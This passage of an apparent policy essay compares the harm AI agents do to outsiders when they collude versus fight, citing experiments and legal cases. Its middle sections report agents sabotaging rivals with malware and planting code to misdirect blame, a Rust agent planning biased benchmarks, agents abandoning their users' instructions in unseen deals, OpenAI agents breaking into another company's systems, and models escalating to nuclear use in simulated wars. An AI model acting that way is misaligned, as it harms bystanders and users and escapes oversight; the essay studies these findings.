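In the last row of the table, customers don't fund the prize. Suppose the two poster shops fight over a web address worth $1,600 to either of them, and posters cost the same whoever gets it. Outsiders then bear only the spillover. Two rivals together spend $800, so the spillover matches the $2,400 harm of a full cartel when *s* is 3. The matching value of *s* falls to 2 with four rivals, who spend $1,200, and to 1.5 with a very large number of rivals. A half-successful cartel costs buyers $1,400, which the spillover from a fight between two rivals matches when *s* is 1.75.

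Whether 3 is a high value for *s* depends on how the rivals fight. A lawsuit between two shops takes up some of a court's time but otherwise does little to outsiders, so *s* is probably close to zero. An attack on a network can cost the attacker one hacker's fee and interrupt service for everyone who depends on the network, so *s* could easily be far above 3. Nothing in the contest itself limits *s* in that case, because neither rival pays for the damage.

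### How the damage reaches outsiders

A fight between agents harms outsiders most directly through a system that the rivals share with other people, such as the hosting company in the poster example, a payment service or a marketplace. An agent that wants to stop one user of such a system may find it easiest to shut down the whole system.

Agents can also use up a common resource without any hostility. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and each began checking and resubmitting about 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

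This is congestion, structured like a contest. Each agent improves its own chances by sending more requests, and because an extra request takes almost no resources, the usual limit on effort disappears. The agents don't have to dislike each other or even know that the others exist. Anyone else who needed that system would have found it unavailable, as they would have if someone had attacked it. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on rules for using the resource, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model cooperates.

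Agents that control machinery, vehicles or weapons could cause physical destruction when they fight. No experiment has had rival AI agents fight with real equipment, so the evidence comes from simulated wars. Outsiders can also face a smaller cost even when nothing breaks. Tullock pointed out that theft leads thieves to spend on stealing and potential victims to spend on protection. Similarly, a pharmacy that shares a host with two feuding shops may pay for a second host in case of an attack.

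Agents can harm an outsider by cooperating, so damage to an outsider doesn't prove that they were fighting each other. Anderson describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents shared methods through a hidden message board, and some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it.

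### Why agents keep escalating

A fight can start between agents that would both prefer peace. Suppose two agents share a market and earn $800 a day each. If one attacks while the other is unprepared, the victim earns nothing and the attacker earns $700, because the attack costs money and drives some customers away. If both attack, each earns $300. Neither has a reason to attack a rival it trusts not to attack, since $700 is less than $800.

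Let *q* be the probability, as one agent sees it, that the other is about to attack. Waiting is worth 800(1 − *q*) and attacking is worth 700(1 − *q*) + 300*q*, so attacking is better whenever *q* is above one quarter. An agent that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be peaceful therefore still does better by attacking first.

This makes misreading dangerous. If a software fault takes down an agent's website and the agent mistakes it for sabotage, its estimate of *q* may rise above one quarter, leading it to attack. The rival, which had done nothing, now has real evidence of hostility and a reason to retaliate. If it does, its retaliation seems to confirm the first agent's mistaken belief.

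In the contest formula, rivals stop spending because each dollar they spend is a loss to them. But an agent has no basis for deciding when to give up if it is told to finish a task and given no budget and no guidance on what to do when another agent is working toward the opposite result. If only one of them can succeed, each gain by one gives the other a reason to try harder.

Anderson expects that training agents in competition with one another could cause more conflict, and that teaching them to resist manipulation by other agents could make them stick more firmly to their current goals. Agents that resist manipulation may also be harder for their owners to stop.

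### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic tested what happens when agents receive incompatible instructions, after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine they could all access. Each was told to use a different programming language, so only one could succeed. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

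Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive malware to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Some deployed code that appeared to belong to another agent, which would lead a victim to blame the wrong rival.

The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up and refused to take part, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

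The truces typically began when the agents realized that their peers had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in notes the others could read, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

The 98% figure measures only how the fights ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't reliably bring better coordination, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. Even a ten-minute fight that ends with an apology may have cut off everyone who was using the program. A Mythos Preview agent raised this danger when it considered locking out its peers. It recognised that a lockout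 might harm real colleagues, but it feared the alternative was "an infinite deploy war" that would make the live service unusable.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents replaced the fight with a tournament. They agreed to measure how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep it. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust, accepted the result, and abandoned what their users had asked for. The Rust agent had planned to suggest measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust.

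A tournament wastes very little compared with hours of sabotage, and anyone who relied on the program would have been better off with the tournament. But the agents ended their fight with a deal that none of the three users had seen, and two of those users lost the work they had asked for. Those two may count as outsiders to the deal, even though they were principals in the fight.

All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which probably helped each one guess what the others would accept. Agents from different developers may find it harder to reach a truce. The agents also ran unsupervised for the full four hours. An owner who checked after 15 minutes could have ended many of these fights by changing one instruction.

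### Simulated nuclear crises

The largest spillovers would come from war, and researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which didn't have to match their action. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

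Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and an accident raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2's choices were still extreme. In one game it ordered an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident turned that into a full exchange.

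Threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at the nuclear level, and after only 18% of uses of tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions available in the tournament, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

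A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other two models. When the scenario had a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some still predicted it on the turn GPT-5.2 struck. Escalation also depended on which models played each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played one 40-turn game without going beyond signalling, whereas two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

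Fear of a first strike also had opposite effects in different games. In a scenario built around that fear, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another game of the same scenario, Claude reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. An agent with an incentive to strike first may still hold back if it can recognise how its own actions look to a rival.

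Payne's set-up encouraged escalation. The scenarios gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some, a leader was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that plays such a part aggressively may be following its instructions well. The results show who won and how far each side escalated, but not how many people would have died, so they can't supply a value for *s*.

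A second test gave much more restrained results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models each question five times, with a fixed list of answers to choose from. On escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and almost all of those answers were threats. Every model chose to use a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

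GPT-5.2 appears in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Payne's figures count whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. An agent with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of such games. Repetition therefore explains some of the gap, but not rates of 64% to 86%. The rest probably comes from facing an opponent that responds, and from the roles and deadlines. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only about four percentage points, far less than it changed with a deadline in Payne's games.

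The benchmark has weaknesses. It uses single questions, which exclude a rival's response and private talks, and it has no answers from human experts for comparison. The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now a model is more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it. An official who asked only once would not see that the advice might have been different on another run.

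Both studies used models older than those in the latest vending-machine tests, and newer ones may behave better or worse, as the codebase experiment found within a single family of models. A bigger problem in applying any of these experiments to deployed agents is that the researchers set most of the conditions that determine the harm to outsiders. They made the agents' goals clash, ruled out intervention, and chose what the agents could reach. In ordinary use, two agents may rarely receive incompatible instructions, and an owner may notice the conflict within minutes. But the agents may also share a system with thousands of strangers, with nobody watching overnight.

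## Who counts as an outsider

Shop owners lose money when their agents fight each other and gain when the agents collude. These losses and gains belong in a comparison of harm to outsiders only if the owners count as outsiders. Someone who owns and runs a shop is plainly not an outsider. It is less clear whether a company's thousands of small shareholders are outsiders when they have never heard of its pricing agent.

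Under the working definition, an outsider is someone who directs none of the rival agents and didn't agree to the outcome. Another definition would count anyone who loses overall from what the agents do. Judging by control, consent or net loss gives the same result for the pharmacy's patients, but different results for other people.

### Six hard cases

In the example market, full collusion raises the price from $20 to $60 and earns the sellers $1,600 a day. A woman who buys one unit a day pays $40 more. If she owns 2.5% of the sellers and they pay out their profits, she gets the $40 back, and with 3% she comes out $8 a day ahead. She directs no agent and nobody asked her about the price, so she counts as an insider only under the net-loss criterion. Hardly any buyer owns that much. Even if the buyers jointly owned both sellers, they would lose $800 a day as a group, because the $1,600 profit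 is less than the $2,400 they lose as buyers.

A worker at a colluding firm rarely controls its agent, but may gain or lose from what it does. The cartel cuts sales from 80 units to 40, so if working hours fall in proportion, workers lose half of them. A colleague whose bonus depends on profits may gain. The employee who writes the agent's instructions directs it, so she is an insider even if her pay never changes.

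Workers and customers can also lose together. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites an Oxford analysis of 1.5 million Uber trips in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. They concern one company's pricing, not collusion, but they show why counting only customers can miss part of the harm.

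Suppose that two of three poster shops fix their price at $15. The third knows nothing about the agreement, gets extra customers, and raises its price from $12 to $14. Economists call this umbrella pricing. The third shop's customer loses $2 and is an outsider by every criterion, although the shop that charged the extra $2 did nothing wrong. Customers of all three shops consent to the purchase, since nobody forces them to buy a poster, but the cartel works because they have no chance to refuse the agreement behind the price.

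Taxpayers may have to pay to repair what a fight between agents destroys. If a city of a million people spends $2 million restoring a damaged network, each resident loses $2. At most, residents agreed to let the city spend their money on repairs, not to the attack itself. A rule that ignored individual losses under $5 would exclude every resident, so the entire $2 million would go uncounted.

People not yet born can't control an agent or agree to anything, so they are outsiders by both of those criteria. It is harder to say that they suffer a net loss. A major war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so many people born after it would not have existed without it. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One reply is that the war did harm if the people born after it have worse lives than the different people who would otherwise have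 been born. A sum of losses can include this harm, but a court would struggle to find a claimant.

The last case is a user whose own agent reached a truce by dropping the user's instructions, without the user having any part in the deal. Two of the three agents did this in the truces over the shared codebase.

| Person | By lack of control | By lack of consent | By net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who owns 3% of the colluding sellers | Outsider | Outsider | Insider |
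| Worker at a colluding firm | Usually an outsider | Usually an outsider | Depends on hours and pay |
| Customer of a firm outside the cartel | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |
| Taxpayer who pays for repairs | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |
| Person not yet born | Outsider | Outsider | Unclear |
| User whose agent dropped the instructions | Insider, if giving an instruction is control | Outsider | Outsider |

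The last row suggests that the working definition should count a person as having control only if they could have changed the particular outcome. Having given an agent an instruction at some point isn't enough. The users whose agents yielded would then count as insiders during the fight but outsiders to the truce.

Whether someone has suffered a net loss depends on the baseline, which for this comparison should be independent rivalry. A shop that loses customers because its rival sells a better poster is worse off than it was yesterday, but competition is supposed to have that effect, so the shop has lost nothing relative to the baseline. The poster buyers who paid $15 have each lost $3 relative to it.

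### A say for everyone affected

A familiar principle in democratic theory is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that this principle, applied consistently, gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. We can't use a decision's actual effects to determine who gets a vote, because those effects depend on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. Including everyone whom any of the options could affect doesn't solve the problem, because the options depend on who drew up the list. Goodin took his conclusion seriously as an argument for something like global democracy.

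Asking who is affected doesn't help much to separate outsiders from insiders. The price of a poster affects buyers, people who might have bought, paper suppliers, rival shops and those shops' landlords. Robert Nozick gave a sharper objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice may matter enormously to all four, but none of them has a right to vote on it.

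Nozick's example suggests that being affected isn't enough to make someone an outsider, and that it also matters whether the person had a right to something different. A shop may cut its price without asking its rival, because the rival has no right to keep its customers. But two shops that fix a price deprive buyers of competition they are legally entitled to. Considering rights narrows the group to a manageable size, but someone still has to decide who has which rights, as courts have had to do for decades.

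### Who may sue a cartel

In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the state of Illinois and about 700 local public bodies accused manufacturers of fixing the price of concrete blocks. Masonry contractors had bought the blocks, general contractors had hired the masons, and the public bodies had paid for the finished buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled that, with narrow exceptions, only direct buyers can claim damages under federal competition law. The majority worried that tracing an overcharge through several contracts would make trials unmanageable, and that manufacturers might have to pay for it twice. It also thought that a direct buyer who could claim the full overcharge was more likely to sue than many indirect buyers with small claims.

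Suppose a manufacturer overcharges a mason by $100, and the mason adds $90 to the customer's bill. The mason has lost about $10 but can claim three times the full $100 under this rule. The customer has lost $90 and can't claim anything under federal law, although many states have since allowed such claims. The court chose the claimant who could most easily bring a case, who may not be the person who lost most.

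The rule could matter to people who shop through AI agents. A user whose agent places the order is presumably a direct buyer, while a user who gets the product from a platform that bought it first is an indirect one. Candelon and colleagues report that in August 2026 a federal appeals court treated an agent's actions as its user's, though in a different kind of case, about access to a website. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser shops on Amazon for its users. The court wrote that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", because the agent acts only when its user tells it to. The underlying case continues.

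The EU Court of Justice has recognised a much wider group of outsiders. In *Kone* (2014), a subsidiary of Austria's national railway had bought lifts and escalators from companies outside a cartel. It sought about €1.8 million from the cartel's members, claiming that those companies had charged more because the cartel kept market prices high. The court held that national law can't rule out all such claims. The buyer must show that the cartel was liable to raise non-members' prices in that market, and that the cartel's members could not have overlooked this effect. Cartel members whose software tracks every competitor's price would find it hard to argue that they had overlooked it.

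*Otis* (2019) arose from the same lift cartel. The province of Upper Austria had neither bought nor sold a lift, but it gave cheap housing loans whose size depended on the cost of construction. Because the cartel raised that cost, the province lent more than it otherwise would have, and said it had lost the interest it could have earned on the extra money. The court held that someone who is neither a supplier nor a customer in the market can still claim for a loss that the cartel caused. The province's position is similar to the taxpayer's in the table.

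Even consent doesn't always defeat a claim in Europe. In *Courage v Crehan* (2001), a pub tenant had signed a contract requiring him to buy his beer from one brewer. The court held that national law could not bar his claim merely because he was a party to the contract, but could if he bore significant responsibility for the restriction. It told national judges to consider whether he had been in a much weaker bargaining position. A user who clicks through an AI agent's terms may be in a similar position.

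All these claims depend on an infringement, which under American and European competition law generally requires some form of agreement or coordination. A seller is allowed to decide on its own to match a rival's price. If two agents reach $60 only by watching each other, buyers still lose $2,400 a day and may have nobody to sue.

### Civilians and neutral states

The law of war classifies people mainly by what they do. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and attackers may not target civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. A citizen who voted for the war, pays taxes towards it and owns shares in an arms company is still a civilian. The law protects her as an outsider, although she is not a pure outsider by any of the three criteria, since she had some influence,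 consented and may profit.

States can be outsiders too. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war prohibits warring states from moving troops or supplies across neutral territory, and neutral states must not allow it. A neutral state doesn't have to stop them from using its telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides alike. The hosting company in the poster example resembles a neutral state because it carries traffic for both shops. It would become a participant only if it helped one against the other.

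This protection is weaker than it sounds. An attack on a military target may lawfully kill civilians if the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and their families generally have no right to compensation. A price-fixing cartel can't defend itself by arguing that its profits justified the overcharge. So the law recognises many people as outsiders to a war and limits how much harm the fighters may do to them. It recognises fewer people as victims of a cartel, at least in America, but they can recover their money.

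### Third parties in agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Desai and Riedl (2026) stress in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that this law involves a principal, an agent and the third parties with whom the agent deals. If principals could keep an agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent's word, and principals could shift costs onto others. A contract therefore binds the principal if the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to make it. An agent who conceals the principal's existence or identity is also liable on the contract.

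A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for software in a case that Desai and Riedl describe. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents. The rule about concealed principals is harder to apply, because an AI agent has no money to pay damages. If the agent writes under a pseudonym, as in the vending-machine test, a supplier may not find out whose promise it has accepted.

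Agency law mostly protects outsiders who deal with an agent or are legally wronged by its actions. An agent owes a duty of loyalty only to its principal. Desai and Riedl want developers to build that duty into AI agents, since the usual computer-science view of agents leaves it out. Such a duty would have helped the users who lost their work in the codebase truces. But agents with a stricter duty of loyalty might have kept fighting, which would have harmed everyone else who relied on the program.

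### Does having an agent make someone an insider?

If outsiders suffer because nobody bargains for them, the obvious remedy is to give them agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of how well agents represent people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees put their belongings up for sale in an office marketplace. Each had $100 to spend, and a short interview with Claude produced the instructions for each employee's agent. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

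Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead, and didn't know which model they had. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus, though the buyer and seller were the same people.

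The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

These participants were formally insiders, since they had volunteered and had told Claude in the interview what they wanted to buy and sell. But they couldn't intervene, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Those with Haiku probably did better than if they hadn't traded, but worse than if they'd had a better agent. The volunteers all worked for one AI company, so other people might notice more or less.

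A second experiment gives a sense of how much money is at stake in larger purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and each buyer had a budget. The baseline used DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average selling price by about 1% to 2%, and replacing the seller lowered it by 7% to 14%. Because the seller's costs stay the same, its profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price.

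Consumers fare better than merchants in that comparison, but their agents made other mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, the highest rate among the nine models, though some budgets were below cost by design. Some agents revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the list price. A user whose agent spends money against instructions has not agreed to the purchase in any ordinary sense, but the contract may still bind them if the agent appeared to have authority. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. Even if both sides' agents improve, a gap between them can persist.

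People without agents don't always do worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different, private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two separately decided whether to accept. If both accepted, the software picked one at random. Each trade changed what two players held, which could improve or ruin the third player's options for later trades.

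In some games, players could let an AI agent make their moves. Players who had this option but never used it to make a proposal earned 21.6% more than players in an earlier study without AI. The agents seem to have proposed better swaps, which could benefit whoever accepted them. But the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. In games where the AI only gave advice, players accepted almost as many AI-assisted proposals, but those who ignored the advice did no better than the earlier players. At most, these results suggest that an agent working for someone else need not harm the person left out of a trade, at least in a game where most swaps create gains to share.

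### Bringing everyone into the bargain

Some writers expect AI agents to greatly reduce the number of outsiders. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a price for the pollution. But bargaining among thousands of people has always been too expensive. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier suggests that personal AI agents could make it cheap. A delivery lorry's agent would offer money to a family whose child has asthma, or send the lorry down another street. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a single price. In a plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) also imagines agents that act as people's "faithful representatives".

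Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, apply the idea to writers and artists. They count about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies, and the prominent ones involve large organisations such as News Corp. An individual illustrator's work is worth too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but an agent could negotiate permission and payment for the illustrator. They also propose supervising the agents, because the agents could fight or collude with one another.

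Suppose a fight between the poster shops' agents over a web address would cost the shops $800 and the pharmacy's patients $1,200. If the patients have a right to uninterrupted service, the shops must buy their permission to fight. They won't want to, since tossing a coin for the address is cheaper. If the shops have a right to fight, the patients could pay them up to $1,200 not to. Both cases end in peace, but in the second the patients have consented and still lose money, and the shops have learned that threatening to fight is profitable. Consumers in El Salvador paid for a pact between gangs in a roughly similar way, through higher prices.

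Krier accepts that the starting rights determine who ends up richer, and says that existing law and democratic politics should settle those rights. Bargaining therefore still requires a decision about who is entitled to what, and makes that decision more important because agents will trade on those entitlements millions of times.

The residents' coalition replaces thousands of separate offers with one price, as a cartel does. If residents use the same method to demand money from a developer, the people who later rent the new flats may pay for it. Krier recognizes that some people lose from blocked building projects without knowing it, and proposes that their agents claim compensation from whoever blocks a project. An agent can do that more easily for someone who already lives in the town and pays high rent than for someone who would have moved there.

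Krier answers the objection that rich people will have better agents by saying that computing costs are falling, that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents. The phone comparison isn't convincing, because a bargaining agent's results depend on the agent it faces, while a phone works just as well when someone else buys a better one. In Project Deal, everyone had an agent, but people with the weaker model still got worse prices. A reader's comment published by the Cosmos Institute, which hosts Krier's essay, adds that a stronger agent might also cheat the payment system that is supposed to enforce the deals. Vouchers would have to buy agents about as good as those of the companies on the other side, which would cost much more than a basic service for everyone.

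Making bargaining easier can also leave everyone worse off in ways no single user can prevent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues warn in *The Coasean Singularity?* that even if each person has good reason to adopt an agent, the overall result may be poor when agents burden one another. One example is the congested job queue described earlier, where every agent was representing its user.

Some people can't take part in the bargaining at all. An agent for people not yet born would have no client to consult, so someone alive today would have to write its instructions. A patient can't bargain over an attack that begins and ends within ten minutes, so the rules would have to forbid it in advance. Krier concedes that bargaining does not work for catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, and leaves their prevention to the state. The largest spillovers from conflict would therefore remain outside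 the bargain even if the rest of the proposal worked.

### How the definition can reverse the ranking

Suppose thousands of small shareholders own the two sellers in the example market but neither direct the agents nor buy the product. If the agents collude fully, buyers lose $2,400 a day and the shareholders gain $1,600. If the agents instead compete on price but fight over a web address worth $1,600, they spend $800 of the shareholders' money that they could have saved by tossing a coin for the address. Suppose also that each dollar of that spending does $1.50 of damage to strangers, or $1,200 in total.

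| Whose gains and losses count | Loss from collusion | Loss from the fight | The fight is worse if each dollar spent does more damage than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with no stake in either seller | $2,400 | $1,200 | $3 |
| Everyone who directs no agent, with gains subtracted from losses | $800 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Everyone who loses, with no subtraction for other people's gains | $2,400 | $2,000 | $2 |

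In the first row, collusion is twice as bad as the fight. In the second, the fight is two and a half times as bad as collusion, although the agents' behaviour is the same. The second row counts shareholders as outsiders because they have no control, so their dividends cancel two thirds of the buyers' loss, even though the buyers never receive that money. The third row avoids this by counting only losses, but it includes the $800 that shareholders lose in the fight, which the first row leaves out because shareholders own the companies that are fighting. Anyone who accepts the second row must rank a fight that costs shareholders $800 as worse than the cartel if it harms a stranger at all.

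## What happened to bystanders when violent rivals made peace

To compare collusion with conflict directly, we would need to measure outsiders' losses while rivals fought and again after the same rivals began to cooperate. The experiments with AI agents don't allow this. The truces over the shared codebase came closest, but nobody outside the test depended on that program. Such a sequence is rare among people too, and violent rivals seldom leave usable records. In El Salvador, however, two gangs at war made peace on a known date, and one of the companies they extorted had kept a record of its payments.

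### The pact of March 2016

Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18 had more than 60,000 members and got most of their income from extortion. They fought over territory because the gang that held a neighbourhood could extort its businesses. In 2015 El Salvador's murder rate was 103 per 100,000 people, the highest in the world. On 26 March 2016 the gangs' leaders unexpectedly announced that they would respect each other's boundaries and stop attacking each other's members. A committee of twelve met to settle disputes because, as one representative said, "There's always someone that shoots." Homicides fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed near the new level through 2019.

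The gangs had divided a market, much as a cartel might. The reported terms covered territory and violence, but not prices.

*Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of a large wholesaler that delivers consumer goods and medicines to about 36,000 shops. When a gang stopped one of its trucks, the driver phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang's representative and recorded it. The records include 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019, ranging from 50 cents to $140 and averaging about $8. On days when a gang charged a truck, the truck's payments totalled about $16, half the cost of the driver's labour.

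Policing or the economy may have changed at the same time as the pact, so comparing payments before and after it could mislead. The economists therefore used police records of which gang had committed each killing to form a comparison group, the quarter of municipalities where a single gang was most dominant. A gang that had committed nearly all the killings in a municipality had no local rival to make peace with, so the pact should have changed little there. The comparison group and the contested municipalities had followed similar trends before the pact. Afterwards, gang killings fell in the contested municipalities and barely changed in the comparison group.

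Extortion payments in contested municipalities then rose by 20% to 25% relative to the comparison group. The increase took about four months to become clear. It reached 35% in the more developed municipalities, while the less developed ones had no statistically significant increase. The gangs charged more each time but didn't collect more often.

Gangs fight hardest over the neighbourhoods with the most money, and businesses there pay more whoever is in charge. Before the pact, trucks therefore paid more where the gangs competed, so comparing neighbourhoods at that time would have given the opposite impression, that competition raises extortion.

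### Why peace raised the price

Drivers could not choose which gang to pay, so the pact didn't end any competition on price. Brown and colleagues think the pact raised payments because the gangs had been using the same limited number of members to fight each other and to collect money.

In their model, *h* is a gang's level of violence against its rival and *e* is what it charges for each unit the wholesaler sells. Buyers want α − β*p* units at price *p*, and φ measures how costly policing makes the gang's work. The gang's costs are φ × *h* × *e*. Because this expression multiplies violence by extortion, a gang at war pays more to collect each extra dollar. Two equal gangs that fight each charge

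*e* = (α − 4φ*h*)/(2β).

When the gangs make peace, *h* falls to zero and each charges α/(2β), as a single gang would. This result depends on the multiplication. If war cost a gang φ*h* regardless of how much it collected, fighting gangs would already charge α/(2β), and peace would reduce violence without raising payments.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In contested municipalities, police made more arrests for gang-related threats after the pact, but not for other threats. The time between trucks' payments and deliveries also seems to have increased, as it would if the gangs bargained harder.

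### What shops, customers and patients paid

The wholesaler kept the same routes and customers and raised its prices. Its margin, the difference between what it paid a manufacturer and what it charged a shop, rose by about 12% on deliveries nearest to an extortion payment. The increase came to almost a dollar for each extra dollar of extortion. Because the average margin was about $5 on a $31 sale, it added roughly 2% to what the nearest shops paid for their goods. Shops farther away faced smaller increases. Margins rose most on staple foods, which people keep buying when prices rise, so poorer households probably bore a large part of the cost.

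Pharmacies raised drug prices by about 8%, and by about 5% for drugs that treat chronic diseases such as diabetes and asthma. Public hospitals admitted 8% to 9% more patients with these diseases, while total admissions showed no clear change. The average municipality had about 15 such admissions a month, so the increase was one or two a month.

We can be more confident that drug prices rose than that they rose by 8%. The payments in the wholesaler's records seem too small to explain an increase of that size. A 25% increase on a $16 payment is $4, while the average truckload sold for about $3,500. Drugs from other distributors rose in price by a similar amount, which suggests that those companies also paid more but doesn't explain the size of the increase. Pharmacies may have paid the gangs directly, although the health ministry told the economists that this was much less common than extortion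 of suppliers. The price data from before 2016 also cover only three separate months, and the economists put the increase at 12% when they summarized an earlier version of the paper for ProMarket.

### Smaller firms and broken windows

Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer (2023), in *Gangs, Truce and their Effects on Firms*, used official records of Salvadoran firms to compare employment across municipalities with different homicide rates in 2015, expecting the pact to have the largest effect where those rates were highest. Across firms of all sizes, they found no statistically significant effect on the number of workers when they averaged over the whole period after the pact, but yearly estimates showed a significant decline from 2017. The average may hide this decline because it includes 2016, when the pact had no clear effect. The decline was concentrated among firms with fewer than 10 workers,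 which shrank by about 2%, and those with 50 to 99, which shrank by about 8%. They found no clear effect on how many firms opened or closed overall. These results are modest evidence that the pact reduced employment, and nothing in them suggests that it created jobs.

Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer also used a survey that followed about 3,000 small businesses from 2015 to 2019. After the pact, gangs were no more likely to demand money from businesses with fewer than ten workers, and did not demand larger amounts. But those businesses became 6 percentage points less likely to pay when asked, and 10 points more likely to suffer property damage. They propose that owners stopped believing threats of murder because the gangs had promised to reduce killings, so more owners refused to pay and the gangs wrecked their premises.

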